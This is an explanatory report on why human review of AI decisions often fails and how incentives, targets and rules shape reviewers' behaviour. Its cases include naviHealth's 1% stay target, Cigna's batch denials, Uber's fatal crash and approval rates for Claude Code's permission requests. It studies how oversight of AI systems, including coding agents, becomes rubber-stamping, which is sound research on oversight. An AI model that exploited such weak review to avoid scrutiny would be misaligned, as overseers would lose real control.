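# Incentives and clear rules for people who review AI decisions

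## What human review of AI decisions is and why it often fails

In human review of AI decisions, a person checks what an AI system decides or recommends and has the power to change it. Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies rely on this kind of review, and some laws require it. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires "human oversight" of high-risk systems. The people who do the checking have many titles, including referee, moderator, overseer and "human in the loop". This report uses the term *reviewer* for all of them.

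*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by twenty researchers from law, psychology, computer science and neighbouring fields, describes oversight as a deliberate activity. Somebody has to assign it, and the person assigned must both watch the system and step in when something goes wrong. The framework counts oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

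### Before, after and during

Unemployment appeals in Nevada show how human review can work before a decision takes effect. A claimant who disputes a benefits ruling gets a hearing before a state employee called a referee. In March 2026 the state was about to start using a Google-run AI tool after the hearing to go through the record, check the law and draft a ruling, which takes effect only once the referee signs it. In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed some of the documents, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, though the agency's director said both problems had been fixed. Estimates of how long the referee will spend on a draft differ. An official quoted in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) said three to five minutes, but a spokesperson later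 told The Nevada Independent that review could add 10 to 30 minutes.

Review after a decision often starts with a complaint. Facebook's partly automated removal system took down a cartoon about the Colombian police, and in 2022 the Oversight Board, a panel that hears appeals against the company's moderation, restored it. The Board could only undo the removal, not prevent it. Audits also happen after the decision, as when a senior radiologist rechecks diagnoses that colleagues made with an AI tool.

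The newest kind of review happens while an AI agent, a program that carries out many steps on its own, is still working. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it followed 50 or more other requests. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had little to lose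 because they were not working on their own projects, but that doesn't easily explain why the refusal rate fell from 17% to 5% within the same experiment.

Johann Laux, who studies the law of oversight at Oxford, sorts reviewers by whether they can affect the first decision. "First-degree" overseers can, as the Nevada referee does and as a programmer does when approving an agent's commands before they run. "Second-degree" overseers, such as auditors and appeal panels, can only correct a decision after it has been made. *First-line* and *second-line review* are plainer names for the same two categories. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), in contrast, reserves "control" for what people do before or during a system's operation and mostly uses "oversight" for what comes afterwards or at the level of policy, which is close to the reverse of everyday legal usage.

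Agents particularly strain the first line. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in 2026, Laux described people moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they watch the system and can interrupt it but no longer approve each step. Laux added that agents work too fast for anyone to do even that properly without other software to point out where to look.

### What a reviewer is supposed to add

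People want a reviewer to reduce wrong decisions, protect the rights of whoever the decision is about, and be accountable for the result. Appointing a reviewer does not guarantee any of these. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight."

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers reporting experiments in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). But in the experiments that also scored the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. Results varied widely between experiments, and many of the tasks did not resemble review, so the average cannot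 be used to predict how a referee in Nevada will do. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that adding a person to a good system can only help.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates the difficulty with a made-up hospital tool called DocBot. DocBot gets 90% of diagnoses right, and the doctors who check it get 80% right. To improve the results, these less accurate doctors have to pick out the cases where DocBot is wrong and leave the others alone. Patients may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the approval improved nothing.

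The evidence on rights is more direct. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it just as often as others followed the fair one. The professionals' earnings depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, or how much a borrower paid back, and nothing rewarded them for being fair. Some real employers probably pay similarly. In follow-up interviews and workshops,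 participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

Making a reviewer answerable for a system can mean that they end up taking the blame for something they had little chance of controlling. Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, who was streaming a television show, took the blame. Laux does not excuse the driver, but asks why Uber designed such a dull job and left a phone within reach. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues more harshly that promises of human oversight give public bodies a loophole, because they can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the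 person checking it, and avoid answering for the harm.

### Too much trust and too little

*Overreliance* means accepting AI output where the reviewer's own judgement would have been better. The researchers cited in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) define it by what people do and distinguish it from trust. When they are busy, reviewers who think poorly of a system can still approve everything it produces. Some researchers count any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, and this is the definition in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). Only the second definition includes a reviewer who accepts a wrong answer but would also have got the case wrong alone. Such a reviewer needs better training or information more than encouragement to be independent.

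*Rubber-stamping* is approving AI decisions without examining them. It often leads to overreliance, but it can go unnoticed for a long time when the system is usually right.

The opposite fault is needless distrust, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. People sometimes prefer a human forecast to an algorithm's even after seeing that the algorithm is more accurate. Reviewers who do this reject good decisions, and an employer who simply tells them to be more sceptical may make the problem worse. Gaudeul and colleagues saw both faults in one experiment. The discriminatory AI pushed its users towards discrimination, while some users of the fair AI overrode it to suit their own prejudices. Organisations want reviewers to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, which is much harder to achieve than raising or lowering their trust.

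### Why errors get through

A reviewer may let a wrong decision pass because they could not see the error, because they could have found it but looking was not worth the effort, or because they saw everything relevant but did not know the problem counted as an error.

Laux, who proposes six principles for designing oversight bodies, identifies "lack of competence" and "false incentives" as the two challenges facing reviewers on both lines. Most of what reviewers fail to see is a problem of competence. A doctor may know medicine but not how the AI tool tends to fail, and an auditor may need statistics more than medicine. With agents, the problem is often that the record of their actions is long and arrives faster than anyone can read it. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors in such records. A redesigned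 display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Skill can also fade with disuse. Mitchell and colleagues return to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more an automated machine does, the less practice its operator has for when it fails.

Human review can also fail because of the reviewer's incentives, which include pay, the time a manager allows for each case, career prospects, and who gets the blame when a decision turns out wrong. A first-line reviewer may be tired, bored or short of time. A second-line auditor may go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again next year. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) use a simple model to show that even a fully informed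 and rational person will sometimes accept the AI's answer while knowing that their own would more likely be right, because the gain in accuracy is too small to justify the effort of working the case out.

Claude Code's users may show the same pattern. Anthropic reports that they reject only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans the agent shows them for a whole job. Plans may be wrong more often, or more a matter of taste. But plans also come up less often than commands and decide more, so users gain more from reading each one.

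A reviewer may also not know what counts as an error. In Laux's hiring example, a developer builds a tool to choose people for interview and defines it as fair if the less successful group's selection rate is at least 80% of the other group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the reviewer ought to object, but many would see nothing wrong, and a supervisor might well agree with them. Even an exact threshold, then, does not settle what a reviewer will treat as a mistake. Without a threshold, people improvise, and the user studies of agents found that participants' idea of a correct answer shifted as they went along. The professionals in the European experiment asked for better guidance on when to override, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European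 Commission's short account of that research, addresses their request.

Instructions take two basic forms. A *rule*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, determines in advance what the answer will be when certain facts are present. A *standard*, such as "do not drive at excessive speed", sets a goal and leaves its application to judgement.

This report covers incentives and instructions, and discusses training and screen design only where they affect either one. Incentives and instructions are hard to separate in practice. A reviewer who is unsure whether something counts as an error has one more reason to let it go, since reviewers rarely have to defend agreeing with the system.

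### An invented benefits agency

In a made-up example, a benefits agency's AI system drafts 10,000 decisions a month, and 3% of them are wrong. A reviewer's quick glance at a draft takes 30 seconds and catches 10% of the errors. A careful check takes 6 minutes and catches 80%, but it also wrongly reverses 1% of the correct decisions. The reviewer's time is worth £20 an hour.

These figures are assumptions, though some roughly match real ones. The glance does slightly worse than Anthropic's testers did, and six minutes falls between the two estimates from Nevada. An error rate of 3% assumes a more accurate AI than Nevada's contract with Google calls for, which is one that rules correctly nine times out of ten. I have no real figures to compare with those for the careful check, and a real agency would have to measure its own.

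Suppose an AI's draft decision refuses a claim and the reviewer grants it. This is an *override*, because the reviewer has replaced the AI's decision with another. If the refusal was wrong, the override corrects an error. The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects. An override that turns a correct decision into a wrong one is a *wrong reversal*.

The agency could pay reviewers for accuracy or for catching errors. *Accuracy pay* depends only on whether the final decision is correct, so a reviewer can earn it by approving a correct AI draft without reading it. *Pay per verified catch* is a bonus only for correcting a confirmed AI error. To pay it, the agency must know which drafts were wrong, and real errors may take months to surface or never surface. To get around this, it can insert *planted errors*, which are wrong AI outputs whose right answers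 it already knows. Researchers call these "sentinel tasks". *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a scheme in which the employer announces how often such tasks will appear and pays a bonus for each one a worker gets right. Workers don't know which tasks are planted, and if they learn to spot them, the scheme no longer rewards care on the rest.

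## Finding out what reviewers are rewarded for now

Before changing anything, an organisation should list what its reviewers currently gain and lose by accepting the AI's output, overriding it, or escalating the case to someone more senior. Each choice takes time and paperwork, and may also affect the reviewer's targets, pay and standing with managers.

At the invented benefits agency, a reviewer who glances at drafts gets through 120 an hour, and one who checks them carefully gets through 10. If the manager sees only the number of cases closed, the careful reviewer looks one-twelfth as productive, and the errors they caught don't show up. The agency may not have intended to reward speed over care, and its written policy may even encourage overrides. The manager's monthly spreadsheet is therefore a better guide to what reviewers are rewarded for than the policy, and so is asking reviewers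 what happened to the last person who disagreed with the system a lot.

### Staying within 1% of a prediction

NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages the care of older Americans after they leave hospital. It works for insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the public insurance for people over 65. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million earlier ones and predicts how many days the patient will need in a nursing home. A case manager, often a nurse or therapist, then follows the patient and either supports a longer stay or recommends that payment stop. A company physician makes the final decision on stopping payment.

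Ross and Herman (2023), two reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained documents describing the case managers' performance goals. In 2022 the company wanted patients' stays to be within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted. In 2023 it narrowed this to less than 1%. The target applied to the combined stays of a case manager's patients, so if ten patients had 100 predicted days between them, their actual total was supposed to differ by less than one day.

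A 1% limit leaves very little room. One case manager had 27 patients, among them a man in his eighties with a predicted stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, their predicted stays would total 459 days, and 1% of that is less than five days. A nursing home association told a Senate inquiry about a patient for whom the algorithm predicted a stay of about 13 days, although the patient's prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days longer. Supporting that patient's full treatment would have taken more than three times the whole allowance, unless other patients left early. The 2023 limit counted patients who left early, including those who soon went back to hospital, so a patient's quick return to hospital would have improved the case manager's figures.

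Here is the list for a naviHealth case manager in 2023, drawn from Ross and Herman's documents and interviews.

| Choice | Time and paperwork | Target | Pay | Standing with managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the predicted date | Two rounds of conversations about the date with the patient and the nursing home, all logged | Met | Unknown | No questions, unless the patient appeals |
| Override it and support a longer stay | More work on a patient who stays on a list of 27 to 40 | Every extra day counts against the 1% | Unknown | Managers ask why, and suggest retraining if it happens often |
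| Escalate to a company physician | Medical records to assemble and a case to argue | Extra days count if the physician agrees | Unknown | Former staff say most requests for more time failed |

Nothing in the table depends on whether the patient was well enough to go home. Even an appeal worked against the case manager, because it usually added several days to the stay and supervisors then wanted to know what had gone wrong. A successful appeal would therefore have hurt the figures in the same way as an unnecessarily long stay.

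The company also prepared case managers for arguments with nursing homes. If a nurse said a patient was not safe to leave, a training document suggested replying that the prediction already accounted for how ill similar patients had been, and asking why this patient was different. NaviHealth told the reporters that the aim was to draw out evidence for a longer stay. This may sometimes have worked, but it also left whoever disagreed with the algorithm to prove it wrong.

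UnitedHealth said it did not push employees to use the tool to deny care. It said the 1% target was one of several measures, and that missing it only led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons. The one dismissal that Ross and Herman describe in detail is consistent with both accounts. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, says naviHealth fired her for missing goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for late paperwork, which she blames on having too many patients.

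On paper, case managers had a good deal of freedom. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) explains that they may approve care, but only a physician may deny it, after reviewing the individual case. An auditor who read those rules would see a safeguard for the patient, because one person can approve care but a denial takes two. The rules would not have shown the auditor that the target discouraged case managers from approving care.

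Physician review may not have helped much either. NaviHealth now has about 2,000 case managers and 122 physicians. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that physicians were cutting off patients the staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told staff that one physician who did this repeatedly "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read the whole file.

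Former employees mostly blame management rather than the algorithm. Several found its predictions useful, and they say the pressure began when Optum, a division of UnitedHealth, took over in 2020. If they are right, reviewing changed considerably once managers began to treat the predictions as deadlines, though the tool stayed much the same. That is about as close to an experiment as any of these failures comes, but the evidence is weak because the reporters spoke to only a handful of former employees, and Optum also enlarged the clinical staff and standardised their training at about the same time.

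Better evidence may come from a lawsuit. In November 2023, families of patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that the algorithm had replaced the clinical staff and physicians their insurance documents promised. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over evaluation, pay and disciplinary records, going back to November 2017, for the case managers and physicians who make these recommendations. The judge rejected UnitedHealth's argument that such records were irrelevant, and included the earlier years so that the families could compare incentives before and after the algorithm was introduced. These records could fill in the pay column of the table.

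The judge also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The judge's order gives no year-by-year figures, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the algorithm and how much from the 2020 takeover or the targets that followed. The court has not decided whether the algorithm made any coverage decisions. In September, the same court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the families' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October. Humana, another naviHealth customer, faces a similar class action.

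### Counting cases at Cigna

NaviHealth's target measured agreement with the algorithm. Cigna, another large American insurer, measured speed, and seems to have ended up with even less review.

Cigna's system, PxDx, is simpler than most of what people now call AI. It holds a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for each diagnosis and flags any claim that doesn't match. A physician employed by Cigna then signs the denials, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's physicians had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One physician denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening the patients'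 files.

Every month these physicians received a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. The reporting doesn't establish whether their pay depended on it. But opening even one file would have taken at least a few minutes, in which a colleague could sign hundreds of denials. Since accepting took only a click, a physician who spent time overriding denials would have looked slow on the scorecard.

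Cigna might have wanted it this way because it saved money. Former executives said that a properly reviewed denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the company had often found it cheaper just to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. A company presentation estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a proper review costs a few hundred dollars, the plan could save money only if physicians didn't read the files, so no bonus scheme for them could have fixed the problem.

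Errors rarely came back to the people who made them. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for his vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, although the test was meant to detect one. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

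Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx exists to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody goes without care, since the review happens after treatment. Ron Howrigon, a former executive, doubted this because Cigna had been paying these claims before. The Hospitalist reported that two members of Cigna's plans later sued in California, arguing that the company breaks a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Cigna called the suit "highly questionable". It was still pending in September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) by Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

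### A bonus for the wrong things at Uber

Uber's rules for the operators of its self-driving test cars looked strict. Operators could be fired for touching a phone while operating a car, and every car had a camera pointed at the operator. The operator in the fatal March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, still streamed television at the wheel.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such crashes, found that supervisors rarely looked at the camera recordings. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine of them and gave the other nine more training. Uber could not say how often it checked, but most checks followed a report of a problem. An operator could reasonably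 expect to use a phone unnoticed, and getting caught might lead to more training rather than dismissal.

Uber also paid a bonus for professionalism, collaboration, and initiative or ownership, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*. None of these criteria measures whether an operator is watching the road. The operator in the crash had won the bonus for the last quarter of 2017, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever looked at her recordings. On the night of the crash, she was driving a loop she had driven 73 times before, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.

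Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier and gave both jobs to one person. The company told investigators that this change let it run more cars. The NTSB thought the second person had been useful as another pair of eyes and as a reminder to the first. Uber also relied on operators to report each other's violations, and the change removed the colleague best placed to notice them.

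Better incentives might not have been enough. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and the NTSB treats the operator's distraction as a typical result of this. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, and its own system would not brake to soften a crash it could no longer prevent. But the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing causes.

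When Uber started testing again in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. Whenever the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sent an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor. An internal audit had also recommended that Uber change how it measured operators' performance, to reward safety. So much changed at once, and the cars now stayed under 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop, so nobody can tell which changes mattered.

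NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had already declined to charge Uber. The defence lawyer argued that with only one person in the car, a crash was just a matter of time.

### How far these cases can be trusted

All of these failures became public because somebody leaked documents, went to court or died. Reviewers who correct an AI system's mistakes don't usually appear in court records, so these cases can't show how common bad incentives are. The witnesses also had their own interests, since Lynch had lost a job over the targets and UnitedHealth and Cigna were defending themselves.

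It is also hard to separate the effect of incentives from other causes. Cigna's physicians were short of information as well as time, because the claims reached them without the patient's file. NaviHealth's case managers had too many patients. One who had 27, and had recently had as many as 40, told STAT it was impossible to do everything properly. That might have been just as true without a 1% target. The cases show only that an organisation can give qualified reviewers the formal power to disagree and still put them at a disadvantage when they do.

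### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Poland's job centres are often cited as an example of rubber-stamping. In 2014 they began using a computer-scored interview to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help each person could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The report attributes this partly to clerks' lack of time and fear of what supervisors would say, and partly to their belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government abandoned the scheme in 2019.

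Their explanation may well be right, but the 0.58% doesn't prove it. At the benefits agency, 300 of the 10,000 monthly drafts are wrong. Reviewers who only glance at the drafts catch 30 errors, so their override rate is 0.3%. If the agency bought a much better system that got only 30 drafts wrong, and its reviewers caught every one, their override rate would also be 0.3%. A manager who looked only at the rate couldn't distinguish these reviewers from the first group, who miss 270 errors a month.

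A high override rate is no more informative than a low one. With the original system, careful reviewers would override 337 drafts, correcting 240 errors and wrongly reversing 97 correct decisions. Someone who reversed 337 drafts at random would have the same 3.4% override rate, but would correct only about 10 errors and wrongly reverse about 327 correct decisions. Setting a minimum number of overrides to prevent rubber-stamping would repeat naviHealth's mistake in the other direction, because reviewers could meet the quota without reading anything.

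Appeals have a similar weakness, even though somebody else has examined the decision. News stories about the UnitedHealth lawsuit often mention an AI with a "90% error rate". As Potter explains, this is the share of appealed denials that patients won, and by the families' own account only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that makes 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials could be nearly all right or nearly all wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, although many others with good cases are too ill or too tired to try.

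The figures for all Medicare Advantage plans are a little more useful, because more people appealed. In 2023 these plans denied 3.2 million requests for approval of care. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. So patients overturned at least 9% or 10% of all denials, whether or not an algorithm was involved. ProPublica reported in a follow-up that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who then chaired a congressional committee, cited a similar 80% figure in a letter to Cigna. She rightly said only what it would suggest about PxDx if Cigna's other plans had similar rates.

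### Reviewers who resisted bad scores

An override rate becomes informative when somebody knows which outputs were wrong. This happened by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016, staff on the county's child-abuse hotline have used a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from county records, to help decide whether to send an investigator. For a time, a technical fault caused some wrong scores to appear on their screens.

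*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores the call screeners saw with those the software should have shown. The screeners had changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where going against it required a supervisor's approval.

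A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the tool would have produced without the fault, and the tool could also misjudge a family when working as designed. So the study shows that screeners resisted miscalculated scores, but not that they were right about which children were in danger. It also covers only one county, and the faulty scores weren't assigned at random. Still, it is better evidence about review than any override rate, because it compares how people responded to good and bad output from the same system.

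One likely reason is that the screeners had more information. They had heard the caller's allegation, which the score left out, and could look up the family's records themselves, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. Cigna's physicians couldn't, because they signed denials without opening the file. But information can't be the whole explanation. NaviHealth's case managers spoke with their patients and had their medical notes, and Polish clerks interviewed the jobseekers they were sorting, so both often had grounds to disagree.

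At Allegheny, a screener needed a supervisor's agreement to dismiss a call with a very high score. UnitedHealth says a naviHealth case manager could approve a longer stay alone. If formal permission mattered most, naviHealth's reviewers should have been more independent than Allegheny's.

What happened after a disagreement may matter more. A screener in Allegheny had to persuade a supervisor about one call, and could argue from the facts of that call. At naviHealth, every extra day was added to a running total, so supporting one patient left less room for the next, however good the reasons were. Child protection differs from insurance in many other ways, and comparing a few organisations can't prove that this difference was decisive. But the comparison suggests asking the benefits agency whether anyone counts each reviewer's overrides, and what they do with the count. Its written policy is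 unlikely to cover this.

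## Choosing which decisions to review and how much time to give them

An organisation that has stopped penalising reviewers for disagreeing with the AI still has to decide which decisions they should review. Reviewing every decision can introduce errors, because reviewers sometimes overturn correct decisions. When the AI is right 97% of the time, they see about 32 correct decisions for every wrong one.

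### When review adds errors

Let p be the AI's error rate, h the reviewer's catch rate, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Reviewers then fix p × h of all decisions and spoil (1 − p) × f of them. Review reduces errors only if

p × h > (1 − p) × f

which is the same as

p > f ÷ (h + f)

For the careful check at the benefits agency, h is 80% and f is 1%, so the break-even error rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.2%. The agency's AI gets 3% of drafts wrong, so review helps. Checking all 10,000 drafts takes 1,000 hours and costs £20,000. It corrects 240 errors and spoils 97 correct decisions, a net reduction of 143 errors at about £140 each.

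Now suppose the agency buys a better system that gets only 0.5% of drafts wrong. Reviewers catch 40 of its 50 errors but wrongly reverse about 100 of the 9,950 correct drafts. The agency has spent £20,000 and ended up with about 60 more errors than if nobody had reviewed the drafts. The reviewers are as good as before and still catch 80% of the AI's mistakes, so a manager who tracks only the catch rate won't see the problem. Wrong reversals are also easy to miss because some give claimants a benefit they aren't entitled to, and those claimants are unlikely to appeal.

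Some errors do more harm than others, and the formula can allow for this by multiplying each side by the harm involved:

p × h × (harm of an AI error) > (1 − p) × f × (harm of a wrong reversal)

Suppose the agency decides that wrongly refusing a claim is five times as bad as wrongly paying one. If the AI's draft refuses a claim, the AI risks the serious mistake and the reviewer risks the minor one, so the break-even error rate falls to about 0.25%. If the draft grants the claim, the risks are reversed and the break-even rate rises to about 5.9%. If the AI is wrong on 3% of refusals and 3% of grants, the agency should check the refusals and accept the grants without review. The figure of five is a policy choice, which the agency should make openly and before it sees which figure would save the most money.

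### Sending people the doubtful cases

Many AI systems can score each answer on how likely it is to be right. Suppose the agency picks out the 2,000 drafts with the lowest scores, and these contain 240 of the 300 errors.

| What reviewers do | Hours | Cost | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | £0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Glance at all 10,000 | 83 | £1,667 | 30 | 0 (assumed) | 270 |
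| Carefully check all 10,000 | 1,000 | £20,000 | 240 | 97 | 157 |
| Carefully check the doubtful 2,000 | 200 | £4,000 | 192 | 18 | 126 |

Checking only the doubtful drafts removes about 174 errors net, more than checking everything, at a fifth of the cost. Of the other 8,000 drafts, only 60 (0.75%) are wrong, which is below the break-even rate. Careful reviewers would fix 48 of those 60 but introduce errors into 79 correct drafts. Even a glance at each of the 8,000 would cost £1,333 in total and catch six errors.

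The result depends heavily on the assumed 240. If the score were no better than chance, the 2,000 drafts would contain about 60 errors, and checking them would remove only 29 net. This plan removes more errors than checking everything only if those drafts contain at least 202 of the 300 errors, about two-thirds. The agency should also keep checking a random sample of the confident drafts, or it won't find out when the score stops working.

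*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this kind of split on fact-checking. Members of the American public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The participants could search the web, but the model could not. The researchers adjusted the model's answers into reliable probabilities, so that about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

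In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. When the probability was 50%, which gave them no help, they still got 62% right. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when the probability was 50%.

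The second stage compared five arrangements with new participants. People who saw the AI's probability and made every decision themselves were right 72.3% of the time, a percentage point below the AI alone. People without the AI were right 68.9% of the time. In the best arrangement, the AI decided when it was confident, and people decided the rest with its probability shown. Accuracy rose to 74.9%, and people spent less than half as much time per statement overall. Accuracy was almost the same, 74.7%, when people didn't see the AI's probability for the statements they decided.

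A perfectly rational reviewer who sees the AI's answer would do at least as well as the AI, because they could always copy it. Agarwal and colleagues blame overconfidence when reviewers do worse. Participants gave about the right weight to the AI's probability but too much to what they had found out themselves. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29% were true.

The gain over the AI alone was only 1.6 points, and trained reviewers might beat an AI on a wider range of cases than the public did. Some organisations also can't let an AI decide anything alone. For them, the experiment suggests that reviewers should see how sure the AI is, but don't need an exact number. A signal with three levels, like a traffic light, worked as well as the full probability, at 72.5%.

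People may want a human to review a model's estimates even when the review makes them less accurate. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe a 2021 experiment in which 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted other people's results in a maths test from short profiles. The students could take an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and the two estimates were almost identical by design. When the students had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% chose the model. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points, and they felt more confident in the result. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates that were badly wrong than ones that were slightly wrong, and when they did, they tended to change them by less.

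The students probably had little information that the model lacked, unlike the call screeners in Allegheny County, who had heard the caller. An organisation choosing which cases to review should therefore look for those where the AI's output is uncertain and also for those where reviewers have or can get information the AI lacks. At the benefits agency, that information might be in a handwritten letter the system can't read, or it might come from a phone call to the claimant that would settle the question.

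### How long a case should take

Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a denial, which was obviously too little, but it is harder to say how much time is enough. The best evidence comes from American patent examiners, who review patent applications rather than AI output but have a similar incentive to approve what they review. An examiner must grant a patent unless they can explain why the application fails, and granting it requires almost no written justification.

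The Patent Office allows examiners less time per application each time it promotes them to a higher pay grade. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours per application in the lowest grade studied and 23.4 in the highest. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications. As the examiners' time per application roughly halved, their grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. They searched less for earlier inventions and were less likely to object that an idea was obvious, which takes especially long to prepare. The extra patents also seem to have been weaker, since the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application, became less likely to grant patents for the same inventions.

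Besides changing the time examiners get for each application, promotion comes with more experience, and at the top grades nobody has to countersign their decisions. But grant rates also rose after the lower promotions, which left the countersigning in place, and the increase was still about 10 percentage points after controlling for years of experience. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random, so senior examiners weren't simply getting better inventions.

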